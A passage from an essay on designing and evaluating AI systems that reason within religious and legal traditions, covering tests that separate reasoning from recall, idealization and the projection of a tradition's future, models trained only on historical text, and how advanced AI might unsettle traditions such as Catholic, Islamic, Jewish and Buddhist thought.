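| No profile | 91% | 9% | 50% |
| With the justice's profile | 83% | 41% | 62% |

The profiles clearly helped, so the models were doing more than recalling outcomes. A justice's philosophy doesn't determine every vote, so even a perfect reasoner would make some mistakes. But the difference between 83 and 41 suggests that the models were still biased towards the known result. A test built on famous rulings in Jewish or Islamic law would have the same problem.

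### Tests that separate reasoning from recall

A designer can give a system tasks on which the three explanations of the IslamicLegalBench scores predict different results. In most of these tests, the system should have access to the relevant books, because a jurist can look up a list of conditions, and access removes much of the advantage of having memorised it.

| Test | Memoriser | Source of plausible generalities | Competent reasoner |
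|---|---|---|---|
| Two cases that differ only in the operative reason | Gives the same ruling for both | Gives the same broad reason for both | Changes the ruling and identifies the fact responsible |
| Invented precedents | Falls back on real law | Adds familiar reasons that the precedent doesn't contain | Applies the precedent's own reason |
| One case under two schools | Gives the better-known ruling twice | Attaches two endings to one argument | Derives each ruling from that school's reason |
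| Bad argument for a right ruling | Accepts it because the ruling is familiar | Accepts it if it sounds legal | Rejects the argument and keeps the ruling |
| Experts grade each move | Reaches the right ending with gaps on the way | Takes steps that would fit many rulings | Makes each step support the next |
| Imitation game | Gives itself away on unusual questions | Gives itself away when a judge presses for detail | Passes for a practitioner |

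**Invented precedents** keep the answer out of the training text. Suppose a court in an imaginary town bans the sale of lamp oil in sealed jars because buyers can't smell whether the oil has gone rancid. May a merchant sell honey in sealed jars? Honey doesn't go rancid, so the court's reason doesn't apply, and a competent reasoner would conclude that the precedent doesn't forbid the sale. A memoriser might forbid it because real jurists often object to goods that a buyer can't inspect. Designers should attribute such rulings to imaginary courts and never to Muhammad, since Muslims regard forging a hadith as a grave sin and a fake one could escape from the test into circulation. (Another way to keep answers out of a model's memory is to train it only on older texts.)

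**Arguing one case under two schools** tests whether the system can keep their standards apart. For example, if asked about trading one pound of iron for two, it should give the Ḥanafī and Shāfiʿī rulings with the right reason for each. It should also be able to tell a Shāfiʿī why the Ḥanafī argument doesn't bind him, which takes more than recalling the two rulings.

The test should include bad arguments for correct rulings, to catch a system that judges an argument by its conclusion. "Whisky is forbidden because it is made from grain" reaches the correct ruling, but the same argument would forbid bread. In Tibetan debate, this argument is said to lack pervasion, meaning that not everything made from grain is forbidden. The test also needs sound arguments, since otherwise a system that rejected every argument would pass. Some of these should lead to rulings that the system's usual school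 rejects.

Grading each step of an argument takes the most expert time. Two practitioners of the relevant school should mark each answer separately, without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it. They can give credit for picking out the relevant facts, naming an authority who really held the view, stating the reason, applying it, and answering the best objection. A written argument doesn't always show how a model reached its answer, so high marks should be backed up by tests that change the facts of the case.

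Experts will sometimes disagree, and their disagreements are worth recording. Zheng and colleagues had three legally trained readers label every opinion in their test set and kept all three labels. Any two readers agreed 69 per cent of the time. The models could answer "hard to say", and all of them did so more often where the readers disagreed. A designer can check for the same pattern in a system that represents a religious tradition. A tradition's standards include which questions count as settled, so the system should be less certain where practitioners disagree.

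### A hundred pairs of cases

Paired cases are the cheapest of these tests to mark, because each case has a definite ruling under the chosen school. Suppose the school is Ḥanafī. In one town, people sell walnuts by weight, and a trader swaps one pound of walnuts for two on the spot. In another, people sell walnuts by number, and a trader swaps a hundred for two hundred. Ḥanafīs would forbid the first trade and allow the second, because their operative reason is sale by weight or volume. (A Shāfiʿī would forbid both, because walnuts are food.)

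The designer should count a pair as correct only if both rulings are right. The table shows why, using 100 pairs.

| System | Single rulings correct, out of 200 | Pairs correct, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives both cases the same ruling | 100 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | About 100 | About 25 |
| Gets each ruling right 95% of the time | About 190 | About 90 |

The system that ignores the operative reason gets 50 per cent under ordinary scoring, the same as guessing, and 0 per cent when scored by pairs. The last row assumes that the system's mistakes in the two cases are independent, so its chance of getting both right is 0.95² ≈ 0.90.

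A system could still do well on the first set by changing its ruling whenever the wording changes. To prevent this, the designer should add another 100 pairs whose cases differ only in some irrelevant way, such as walnuts and almonds both sold by weight, so the ruling should stay the same. A system that always gives both cases the same ruling may do well on these pairs, but it can't also do well on the first set.

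The number of pairs depends on how sure the designer needs to be. Suppose jurists give the test to their students and decide that a system's true success rate must be above 75 per cent before anyone relies on it. The designer therefore requires the lower end of the 95 per cent interval to be above 75 per cent.

| Pairs in the test | Correct pairs needed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 90% passes | Chance that a system with a true rate of 75% passes |
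|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 28% | 3% |
| 100 | 84 | 98% | 2% |

A test with twelve pairs would reject most inadequate systems, but it would also reject a good one nearly three-quarters of the time. A test with a hundred pairs would almost always give the right result for both. The ten puzzles in the Pramana experiment were too few for the same reason.

These figures assume that the pairs are independent. A hundred versions of the walnut case would amount to a single case, so the pairs should come from many chapters of law. At least two jurists should confirm the rulings before anyone tests a system on them. The designer should keep most of the pairs private, as Elmahjub and colleagues did with 80 per cent of their items, because published answers can end up in later models' training text.

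A system that gets 95 per cent of ordinary rulings right but only 40 of the 100 pairs has probably learned the tradition's conclusions without the reasons that decide when they apply. If it gets 90 pairs right but names the wrong reason in a third of them, it may be relying on another feature that changes along with the operative reason. The jurists could then write new pairs in which one changes without the other.

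### The imitation game

In Harry Collins's imitation game, a member of a group sends written questions to two hidden people, one a fellow member and the other an outsider pretending to be one, and then guesses which is which. In one experiment, colour-blind people, who had spent their lives among people who talk about colour, pretended to see colours normally, and the judges had trouble catching them. People with normal vision who pretended to be colour-blind were much easier to catch. Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for years, took a version of the test himself, and none of the nine physicists who compared his answers with a real physicist's identified him as the outsider.

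To test an AI system that represents Ḥanafī law, a Ḥanafī jurist could question both the system and another Ḥanafī jurist, then guess which is which. The designer would repeat the test with many questioners, subtract the wrong guesses from the right ones, and divide by the number of questioners. If 60 questioners made 40 right guesses and 10 wrong ones, and 10 answered "don't know", the score would be (40 − 10) / 60 = 0.5. A score near 0 would mean that the questioners couldn't tell the two apart. A system that only memorises should do well until a questioner describes an unusual case he received last week. A system that reasons competently should handle that case about as well as the jurist does.

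Passing would show that a system can talk as practitioners do, but not that it shares their concerns, just as the colour-blind players still couldn't see red. Failing can mislead too, because a judge may identify the machine for reasons unrelated to law. An editor should give both sets of answers the same length and layout, and the judges should explain their guesses. Their explanations would help separate faults in the system's reasoning ("It asked nothing about the husband before ruling on the divorce") from other giveaways ("nobody cites eleven books in four minutes").

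The choice of judges determines which part of the tradition the game tests. A panel of jurists can tell whether a system passes for a jurist, but the designer would need parents asking the questions to learn whether it can also explain washing before prayer to a child.

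## Projecting a tradition's future without imposing the designer's ideals

A Ḥanafī jurist can check a system's answer about walnuts against his school's existing rule, but he has no such rule for questions his tradition hasn't addressed yet. A system that carries the tradition's argument forward will have to deal with such questions, and its designer can easily settle them by her own idea of where the tradition ought to go.

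In 1950, before Feinstein had ruled on the bat mitzvah, someone could have asked at least three different questions about it.

| Task | Question in 1950 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Will Orthodox Jews come to accept the ceremony? | What families are already doing, and which way rabbis are moving |
| Support | Do the standards of Jewish law give good reasons to allow it? | Texts, past rulings, and the objections to each argument |
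| Idealization | What would Orthodox Jews think of it if they knew more and reasoned better? | Some account of what "better" means |

The answers can differ. A sociologist who knew no Jewish law might have predicted from watching families that the ceremony would spread. A good legal argument for it might have persuaded nobody. A designer who confuses these tasks may present a forecast as a ruling, or her own hopes as what members would think if they thought harder.

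### What people would think if they knew more

Philosophers have used idealization to explain what makes something right or good. In Roderick Firth's ideal-observer theory (1952), an act is right if it would win the approval of someone who knew every non-moral fact, could imagine everyone's experience vividly, and was impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Ideal-adviser theories, such as Peter Railton's, start from a particular person and ask what a fully informed version of her would want for her as she is now. The two selves may need different things, since a fully informed person has no reason to consult a doctor but would probably want her uninformed self to see one.

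In reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases and revises whichever seems less secure until they fit together. This method needs no superhuman observer. Jurists do something similar when they reconcile a principle with an awkward ruling. But people who start from different judgements may end with different sets of beliefs, each of them consistent.

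In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for an extremely powerful AI system that covers all of humanity. According to the definition quoted in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the system would act on what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we would choose to be. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone might turn out not to want to become paperclips, while still disagreeing about much else. Yudkowsky expected his account to hold until late June 2004, but according to a later note it lasted two days.

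A commenter in the online discussion *CEV* would look for agreement among people's wishes before extrapolating them, because the more wishes are extrapolated, the harder it is to make them agree. In Islamic law, the order could change the result. Ḥanafīs, Shāfiʿīs and Mālikīs share the hadith on six commodities but disagree about the operative reason for it. A designer who kept only the shared hadith would have no reason left that she could apply to rice. But if she first extended each school's reason, all three would forbid trading rice for a larger amount of rice.

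### Which ideal self?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who helped write Anthropic's constitution for Claude, raises a more basic objection. If there is no independent moral truth for the ideal self to discover, so that its attitudes determine what is valuable for the actual person, someone has to specify the process that produces the ideal self. Different processes produce selves with different values. Some, such as a blow to the head, are plainly unsuitable, but others are much harder to judge.

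Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist hears about it and wonders whether her ideal self would have read it. She would regard the change as brainwashing. If she read the book, she would regard it as an insight. There seem to be three ways to settle the matter, and none works well:

- She could require full information, whatever anyone thinks of it. That sounds neutral, but it makes her read the novel, which was the point in dispute.
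- She could rely on her present views about how to reflect. Those may conflict, and it isn't clear why they should outrank her present views about helping people.
- She could ask her ideal self. But the egoist would recommend the novel and the altruist would warn against it, so she would have to know already which of them is the ideal one.

Projecting a tradition's future raises the same difficulty. Some religious academies keep students away from historical criticism of scripture, which can weaken their faith. A liberal designer might assume that an ideal jurist would have read it all, while a traditional teacher might reply that an ideal jurist has a trained reverence that such reading damages. Both can accept the phrase "if we knew more" and still disagree about whether it requires the jurist to have read this criticism.

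The best reply is to use idealization as a method, not as a definition. People can usually tell that they would judge better after a night's sleep, a check of the facts and a conversation with an opponent. Once they have done these things, they can choose the next step from a slightly better position, and so on. The altruist might begin by talking to people who have read the novel. Most people already reflect this way, and they can stop if a step looks dangerous. Two series of small steps could still produce different selves, even if the person approved of every step in both, so this method doesn't identify a single ideal self. Carlsmith concludes that people can decide how much authority to give their hypothetical selves, but can't avoid making that decision.

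A tradition's members would have to decide how it develops. A system can offer them a next step and the reasons for it. If the system's designer skips to where she thinks the tradition will end up, she has also chosen how it gets there.

### Continuing someone else's novel

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explains how judges go beyond past decisions without starting afresh by comparing them to novelists taking turns to write one book. Each receives the chapters so far and adds another, trying to make the whole the best novel it can be. If the book were *A Christmas Carol*, a novelist who joined early could treat Scrooge as wicked by nature or as a decent man corrupted by business, but one who joined after Scrooge had reformed could hardly say he was irredeemable.

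The novelist's reading has to fit most of what came before. If several readings fit, the novelist should prefer the one that makes the best novel. For judges, this second test is justification, which means preferring the principle that shows the community's law in the best light as a matter of political morality.

Justification lets the judge's own convictions back in, and Dworkin accepts this. He thinks fit constrains them, though judges with different convictions will sometimes decide differently. That may be tolerable in a judge, who holds a public office, signs her reasons, and can be overruled. None of this is usually true of a software designer. If she asks a model which continuation of a tradition is "best", the answer will depend partly on what she and the model's developers rewarded.

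The designer needs justification as well as fit, because members of a living tradition argue about what it is for, and a system with no account of its purposes couldn't take that argument any further. But she can take those purposes from the members. The system could identify which continuation is best for people who think the law of accidents should compensate victims, and which is best for people who think it should protect trade. She would still decide which groups to include and how much fit to require, so she should publish those choices.

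### From a bottle of poison to a Buick

Edward Levi, in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), used a line of American cases to show how law changes while judges apply it. When someone makes a faulty product, can he be liable to a person who didn't buy it from him? The usual answer in the nineteenth century was no. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), an English court refused to let an injured coach driver sue the man who had agreed to keep the coach in repair, because that man's contract was with the Postmaster General. New York's highest court then decided these cases:

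| Case | What happened | Could the injured side sue? |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomas v Winchester* (1852) | A dealer in medicines labelled a jar of belladonna, a poison, as extract of dandelion. It passed through two druggists to a woman who fell seriously ill. | Yes |
| *Loop v Litchfield* (1870) | A flywheel broke and killed a man who was using the buyer's machine. The maker had shown the buyer the flaw. | No |
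| *Losee v Clute* (1873) | A steam boiler exploded and damaged a neighbour's buildings. The buyer had tested it. | No |
| *Devlin v Smith* (1882) | A high scaffold collapsed and killed a workman. His employer, a painter, had ordered it from a builder. | Yes |

The court explained *Thomas* by saying that the mislabelled poison put human life in imminent danger. Later judges turned this into an exception for dangerous things, and lawyers argued about what belonged in it. Levi thought legal concepts often go through three stages. Judges build a concept by comparing cases, then treat it as more or less fixed while they decide which new cases it covers, and finally it breaks down.

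A careful reader in 1900 could have inferred that someone who mislabelled a poison would almost certainly be liable, and that a maker who told the buyer about a flaw probably wouldn't be. The reader could also have seen that the exception was no longer limited to things like poison and loaded guns, since it had been applied to a scaffold, which is not meant to hurt anyone. The official explanation was hard to defend, because a steam boiler seems at least as dangerous as a scaffold.

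She might then have found a better explanation, that a maker is liable if his product is likely to endanger life when badly made and he knows that other people will rely on his care. In *Thomas* and *Devlin*, the maker could expect other people to use the product without checking it. In *Loop* the buyer knew about the flaw, and in *Losee* the buyer had tested the product himself. The four decisions support this principle fairly well but don't require it, since a cautious judge could have treated the scaffold as one more item on a short list of dangerous things.

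In *MacPherson v Buick* (1916), a car's owner was thrown out when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company. A reasonable inspection would have found the defect. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held Buick liable, distinguishing the flywheel and boiler cases much as the reader of 1900 might have done. The reason model of precedent would also have left him free to do so, since reliance on the maker's inspection was a new factor in the injured man's favour. Cardozo added that, under the old rule, Buick owed a duty only to the dealer, the one person almost certain not to ride in the car.

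In 1900, nobody could be sure that the court would prefer the broader principle, that the principle would apply to a manufacturer that had bought the faulty part from a supplier, or that cars would soon be common. As late as 1915, a federal appeals court in New York decided a similar case, about a Cadillac's wheel, for the manufacturer. So a good system with a library ending in 1900 should have been able to state Cardozo's principle and say what supported it, without being confident that the principle would win.

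### Models that stop at a date

Today's models were trained on text about *MacPherson*, so they can't show what someone could have projected in 1900. Telling them to ignore later events doesn't reliably fix this. Zheng and colleagues found that models predicting Supreme Court opinions leaned towards the known result even when given a dissenter's philosophy. A better test uses a model whose training text ends before the change.

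In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at a related test, though it was only partly dated. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3 on each century's texts, making 18 models. They measured each model's values on 19 scales. In one challenge, an algorithm received the preferences of successive centuries and had to produce a model whose values were close to those of later centuries. Some algorithms trained on each century in turn, while others extrapolated the trend and trained on the result.

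An algorithm that made no forecast and only followed each century's preferences scored highest on this prediction challenge. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and say that the century models reflected historical trends in values poorly. The models were also built on Llama 3, which had already learned about the modern world. Another problem is that the benchmark treats closeness to later values as a "measure of progress", so if a society became crueller, an algorithm that predicted the cruelty would score well.

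More recent projects train models from the beginning on old text. The survey in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918, includes Ranke-4B, a family from 2025 with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Two English models from 2026 are larger:

| | TypewriterLM | Talkie |
|---|---|---|
| Training text ends | 1913 | 1930 |
| Parameters | 7.24 billion | 13 billion |
| Training text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 54 billion | 260 billion |
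| Later facts found in its answers | Founding of Czechoslovakia, Civil Rights Act of 1964 | United Nations, division of Germany |

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, measured how improbable their model found short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, which suggests that the 1930 cutoff largely worked, although some later text leaked in. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced their two examples of leakage to journals that libraries had dated by their first issue. They warn that later social values may have leaked in too, and would be harder to detect. This is a serious problem for testing moral projection, because a model that favours a later view might have reasoned its way there or might have absorbed it from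 a misdated volume.

Designers can also add modern attitudes when they teach a model trained on old texts to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade Talkie's replies, and acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically. After this process, a smaller version replied in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues limited such modern influence by building the sample answers almost entirely from words in their old sources.

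In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared the moral views that Talkie and GPT-5.5 express by having each complete 12 sentences about contested matters, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her. The two models took opposite sides on ten, though GPT-5.5 often refused to take a side until the researchers allowed it only two answers. Early Gallup polls covered eight of the topics, and Talkie agreed with the majority on five. Tossing a coin would do at least that well 36 per cent of the time. The polls were also taken after Talkie's cutoff, some of them decades after, so Yakura and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence about the model's voice and not as a test of public opinion in 1930.

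Dated models are also still weak. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, and many of the questions require an answer from a particular point of view. One asks how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 would have described Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India, and one of the wrong answers comes from a British colonial report. Of the seven models tested, Talkie was the best at rating authentic answers as probable. When models had to write in a given voice, however, Talkie scored 33 and GPT-5.6 scored 72, on a scale where real passages average 90. A designer therefore has to choose between a model that wasn't trained on what happened later and one that can argue well.

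None of these studies tested whether a model could continue a legal or religious argument, though the historian Benjamin Breen suggests simulating debates and legal cases in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* The Buick case would make a good trial. TypewriterLM's texts end three years before the decision, while Talkie's include case law up to 1930 and may well contain it. The test could work like this:

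1. Give the model the four New York cases and the facts about the wheel, with no names. This makes up for its poor memory.
2. Ask for the best argument on each side, and for the probability that the court will hold the maker liable.
3. Compare the probabilities with what courts did, over many disputes. A single case can't show whether 30 per cent was a reasonable forecast, but about 30 in every 100 such forecasts should come true.
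4. Include disputes in which the law stayed the same. Otherwise a model that always predicts reform would look wise.
5. Have legal historians grade the arguments separately, using only what lawyers knew at the time and without seeing the model's forecast.

The last step is needed because a correct prediction doesn't show that the change was justified. A shrewd observer in 1895 would have correctly predicted that the United States Supreme Court would uphold segregated railway carriages, as it did the next year in *Plessy v Ferguson* by seven votes to one. But the lone dissenter had the better argument. Members of a tradition may also change their minds because of fashion, money or force. On MacIntyre's account, a new position is justified if it remedies a defect in the old one, and someone has to examine the arguments to find out whether it does.

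### Keeping the designer's ideals out

A designer can't remove all her own views, but she can look for their effects by having several teams build the system separately from the same records. At least one team should belong to the tradition, and at least two should want the tradition to go in opposite directions. Suppose each system answers 100 open questions. If a single system contradicts itself on 5 when asked twice, but two teams' systems disagree on 30, most of that gap comes from the teams' choices. The teams can then swap parts, such as their source lists or graders, to find out which choice is responsible. Agreement is weaker evidence, since teams that start from the same commercial model may share its biases.

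The system should also return several continuations, each with its reasons, the rulings it would have to abandon, and the members likely to accept it. A single answer can hide a real division. When Yakura and colleagues sampled each of Talkie's verdicts 25 times, its answers on euthanasia and on hitting children were split, although the experiment needed one reference answer for each. Some continuations will offend the designer. According to *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model trained on Classical Chinese repeats its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. If the designer silently deletes such views, she is reforming the tradition herself. She can instead label them and show which members have argued against them and why.

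Finally, members of rival camps should check whether they recognise their own position. A Shāfiʿī jurist could read several statements of the Shāfiʿī view, some by colleagues and some by the system, and say which he would sign. This should catch caricature, a common fault. Underwood and colleagues found that even strong models exaggerate the past, with too many thees and thous and overly pious women. Once the jurist accepts the system's account of what his school holds now, he can say whether each continuation develops or betrays it.

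For the Buick trial, one camp's own argument survives in Chief Judge Willard Bartlett's dissent in *MacPherson*. He pointed out that the car was going only eight miles an hour, and that at that speed a bad wheel was no more dangerous to its passengers than to people in a horse-drawn carriage, who had never been able to sue the maker. A system that argued well for the injured owner but couldn't produce a comparable argument for Buick would probably be favouring the side its designer already knew had won.

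## When advanced AI unsettles a tradition

Cardozo and Bartlett disagreed in *MacPherson v. Buick*, but both argued by comparing the case with earlier ones, as New York's judges had done for decades. In what MacIntyre called an epistemological crisis, a tradition's usual methods of argument stop working. Advanced AI could cause such a crisis in a religious tradition, but it could also do a tradition a great deal of harm without causing one.

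### What a crisis is

MacIntyre's 1977 essay *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science* starts with ordinary people, such as a man who is suddenly fired after believing that his employers and colleagues valued him highly. He no longer knows how to interpret the praise and friendliness that had convinced him. Lutz explains that such a person needs a new account of his past that shows why he held his old beliefs and how they misled him so badly.

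People can draw different lessons from discovering that their judgement has failed. Jane Austen's Emma, who misjudges several courtships, recognises her mistakes and is immediately certain of her new view. Hamlet learns that his standards of judgement could fail him again. MacIntyre thought that philosophers had usually responded as Emma does.

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?*, he applied the idea to traditions. Every living tradition has unsolved problems, so having some is not a crisis. In a crisis, members can no longer settle disputes about central questions by the methods they trust, and using those methods keeps exposing new incoherence. They may need new concepts to get out of it. Any new scheme has to do three things:

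1. Solve the problems that defeated the old one.
2. Explain why the old one could not solve them.
3. Keep enough of the shared beliefs for this to be the same tradition.

One of MacIntyre's examples is Thomas Aquinas. In the thirteenth century, theologians trained in Augustine's thought had to deal with newly translated works by Aristotle, who argued that the world had no beginning, while Genesis says it had one. Some theologians thought they could prove a beginning, and some teachers in Paris thought philosophy led to Aristotle's conclusion. Aquinas argued that neither side had a proof, because God could have made either kind of world, and people could know which he had made only if he told them. This removed the conflict and explained why the dispute had got stuck, since both sides had mistaken plausible arguments for demonstrations. It also kept both the Genesis account and Aristotle's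 strict standard for demonstration.

A tradition can fail to adopt a good repair. Lutz describes how church authorities in Paris and Oxford condemned a number of Aristotelian teachings in 1277, including some of Aquinas's, which made his work dangerous to defend. The next generations took their questions from his critic Duns Scotus. On MacIntyre's account, the tradition then declined through changes that its leading members considered improvements.

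### Whether this answers relativism

MacIntyre argues that people can have rational grounds for preferring one tradition to another, even if standards of reasoning belong to traditions. In his view, a tradition can fail by its own standards, and its members may then find that a rival tradition explains the failure better than they can.

Galileo is the main scientific example in the 1977 essay, and his observations of Venus illustrate the point. In Ptolemy's astronomy, Venus always stays roughly between the earth and the sun, so it should never look full. In 1610, Galileo saw it go through a full set of phases. Jesuit astronomers in Rome, who did not accept that the earth moves, confirmed this the next year. They already held that a theory of the planets must fit what people see, so by their own standards Ptolemy was wrong about Venus. Many Jesuits later learned from Galileo, their rival,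 without accepting all of his conclusions. They adopted Tycho Brahe's system, in which Venus circles the sun and the earth stays still.

*MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* applies this to religion. If another tradition can solve a crisis that a believer's own tradition can't, converting may make her beliefs more intelligible, so it need not be irrational.

Jennifer Herdt argued in 1998 that MacIntyre's theory is incoherent. MacIntyre denies that any standard is independent of all traditions, but he seems to use one when he judges every tradition by how it handles its crises. Micah Lott replied in 2002 that MacIntyre could clarify his position without changing its basic features, and that the charge of self-contradiction misunderstands what he means by justification. Seipel (2015), in *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*), considers the objection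 as a dilemma. Either the theory contradicts MacIntyre's own view of rationality, or it depends on the standards of his particular tradition and so can't be used to answer the relativist. Seipel argues that this objection is mistaken.

The defenders seem right that a claim can come from one tradition and be true of others. Dharmakīrti worked out his rules of inference among Buddhists in India, but he meant them to apply to everyone's arguments. A Ḥanafī jurist can likewise compare MacIntyre's theory with the history of her own school and accept it for her own reasons. The theory would have less force for someone from a tradition whose members saw no need to explain its failures.

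Yoston's undergraduate thesis, *Staying Grounded* (2019), raises a different worry, that a tradition's standards might both cause its crises and be effective at patching them. Members would then count each recovery as further support for the standards that caused the crisis. MacIntyre's demand that a tradition explain its old failure gives some protection, because a mere patch doesn't explain it. But the worry is a good reason not to take a tradition's quick answer to a new question as proof that the tradition is in good order.

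### Four routes

AI could unsettle a tradition in at least four ways, and they don't all lead to a crisis in MacIntyre's sense.

| What AI does | The usual result | When it would be a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Finds contradictions across all the tradition's texts | Scholars reconcile them or record a dispute | Repairs to central teachings keep creating new contradictions |
| Argues better than the experts | The tradition gains good arguments | The best arguments on both sides of central questions are equally strong, and members have no way left to choose |
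| Raises questions about minds and persons | Scholars extend an existing concept | Every extension has consequences that members can't accept |
| Draws people away from their teachers | Teachers lose students and authority | Not by itself |

In *Sic et Non*, written in the twelfth century, Peter Abelard collected apparently conflicting statements by Christian authorities on 158 questions and left the conflicts unresolved. Theology continued, and reconciling such passages became a normal part of a theologian's training.

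An AI system could look for contradictions in a tradition's texts on a much larger scale than scholars can. A library of 50,000 documents contains about 1.25 billion pairs to compare. To see whether scholars were keeping up with the repairs, a designer could record how many new contradictions each repair creates. Suppose the scholars start with 1,000 contradictions, and each repair creates 0.2 new ones on average. They would then have 200 more to repair, then 40, then 8, and would finish after about 1,250 repairs. If each repair created 1.1 new ones on average, they would never finish. That would be a warning sign, though members of the tradition would still have to judge which contradictions were real and which ones mattered.

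Releasing the results one topic at a time would also help. Ramos quotes MacIntyre's complaint that Descartes's advice to doubt everything at once invites "mental breakdown". People repair one part of a tradition by relying on the rest, so a list of every contradiction in it would be hard to use.

Suppose an AI system persuades a panel of Ḥanafī jurists, by Ḥanafī standards, that their school has misclassified some modern commodity. Their standards have worked, even though the jurists lost the argument. But if the system could persuade them of the opposite the next day, either the jurists were easy to persuade or their standards couldn't settle the question. To find out which, someone could give several separate panels both arguments, plenty of time, and an opponent to challenge the arguments. If the panels agreed with one another, the standards would still be working.

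**Lost authority.** People may take their questions to a chatbot instead of their tradition's teachers because it is free and available at midnight. The teachers could lose most of their students this way even if nobody has refuted what they teach. But some people may leave because their teachers couldn't answer a serious question, so it is worth asking those who leave why they did.

Losing teachers can still damage the tradition's reasoning later. Lutz gives a historical parallel. In 1879, Pope Leo XIII called on Catholic scholars to return to Aquinas, whom few of them had studied closely. Professors needed textbooks, but for far too many students the textbooks became an obstacle to the kind of enquiry Aquinas had practised, and Thomism came to look like a system of answers. Chatbots could have the same effect, and their answers are easier to get than a textbook's. Someone who uses a chatbot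 to catch her teacher in a mistake, and then trusts the chatbot completely, has learned that her old beliefs were wrong, as Emma does, but not that her new ones could be wrong too, as Hamlet does.

### Minds and persons

Religious law and theology already deal with non-human minds, though artificial minds are a new subject for them. Catholics have angels, Muslims have jinn, Jews have the golem, and Buddhists believe a being can be reborn in many forms.

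The Catholic Church has answered the question about AI most fully. In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. The note distinguishes, as Aquinas did, between working through a problem step by step and grasping a truth directly. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it, and holds that a person's worth doesn't depend on particular abilities.

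Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. It is dated 15 May 2026, the anniversary of Leo XIII's 1891 letter on industrial workers. Leo XIV had compared AI to the industrial revolution within days of his election, so he was treating AI as a new case for an existing body of social teaching.

On 30 October, Pope Leo XIV addressed AI experts at a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life. According to Perfil's *León XIV alertó sobre el poder de los agentes de IA* (2026), he warned against giving AI agents legal personality or rights, because responsibility for their actions must stay with the people who create them. He called machines tools, not persons, and said that AI has no body and feels neither joy nor pain. In *Report from the Vatican*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who attended, quotes the Pope's first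 point, that people can guide, change or reject AI's uses. The Pope told the experts that the decisive question is "What purpose should it serve?"

Some of these reasons carry more weight than others by Catholic standards. Lacking a body doesn't rule out being a person, because Catholics believe that angels are persons without bodies. The traditional definition of a person, from the sixth-century philosopher Boethius, is an individual substance of a rational nature. This includes a newborn baby, who has a rational nature but can't yet reason, and would exclude a machine that reasons well but has no such nature. Legal personality is a separate matter, since the Church's own law already treats parishes and dioceses as legal persons. The Pope's argument about responsibility is a better objection to legal personality for AI, because a parish has people who answer for what it does.

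So the question fit existing concepts fairly easily. The Pope evidently agrees. The Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) reports that he considered it most urgent to identify international institutions that would put ethical principles into practice. That would be an odd priority if he thought the principles themselves were failing. But if nothing a machine does could show that it grasps a truth directly, no evidence could count against the Church's view that it doesn't. Yoston's worry applies here, since a concept that fits every possible case may do so too easily.

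Muslim authorities have mostly discussed whether AI may issue rulings, but their reasons bear on what AI is. Egypt's Grand Mufti argued that AI bears no religious responsibility. In Islamic law, responsibility normally requires a sound mind and maturity, and it isn't limited to humans. Muslims traditionally hold that jinn must obey God too, and a fourteenth-century Ḥanafī judge, al-Shiblī, wrote a book on the law concerning them. The existing concept of responsibility can therefore be applied to AI, though Muslims could still disagree about why AI lacks it. AI might lack responsibility because it has no mind, or because God has never addressed any commands to it. If people came to believe that some AI system had a mind, the first reason would no longer apply to it, but the second still could.

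Jewish law has a precedent that fits language models unusually well. In the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him. When the man doesn't answer, Rabbi Zeira concludes that a colleague made him and returns him to dust. Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi, who died in 1718, considered whether such a man could count towards the ten needed for public prayer. He decided that he could not, and argued that destroying one isn't murder because the law against murder protects only a person formed inside another person. If such a man is excluded because he can't speak, that reason doesn't exclude a language model. If he is excluded because of how he came into being, no AI system qualifies, however well it talks. But the same reason would seem to exclude a child who developed in an artificial womb, which few rabbis would accept. The question can be stated in Jewish law's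 own terms, and its scholars now have a good reason to decide which explanation they meant.

Buddhists don't believe in a permanent soul, so they can't exclude AI for lacking one. In a conversation with scientists published in *Gentle Bridges* (1992), the Dalai Lama said he couldn't entirely rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer, given the right physical and karmic conditions. This is compatible with Geshe Lodoe Sangpo's doubts about compassion in machines that feel nothing, since a computer that a consciousness had entered would presumably feel. Buddhists can describe this possibility with existing concepts, but those concepts don't give them a way to tell whether it has happened.

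### What would count as a real crisis

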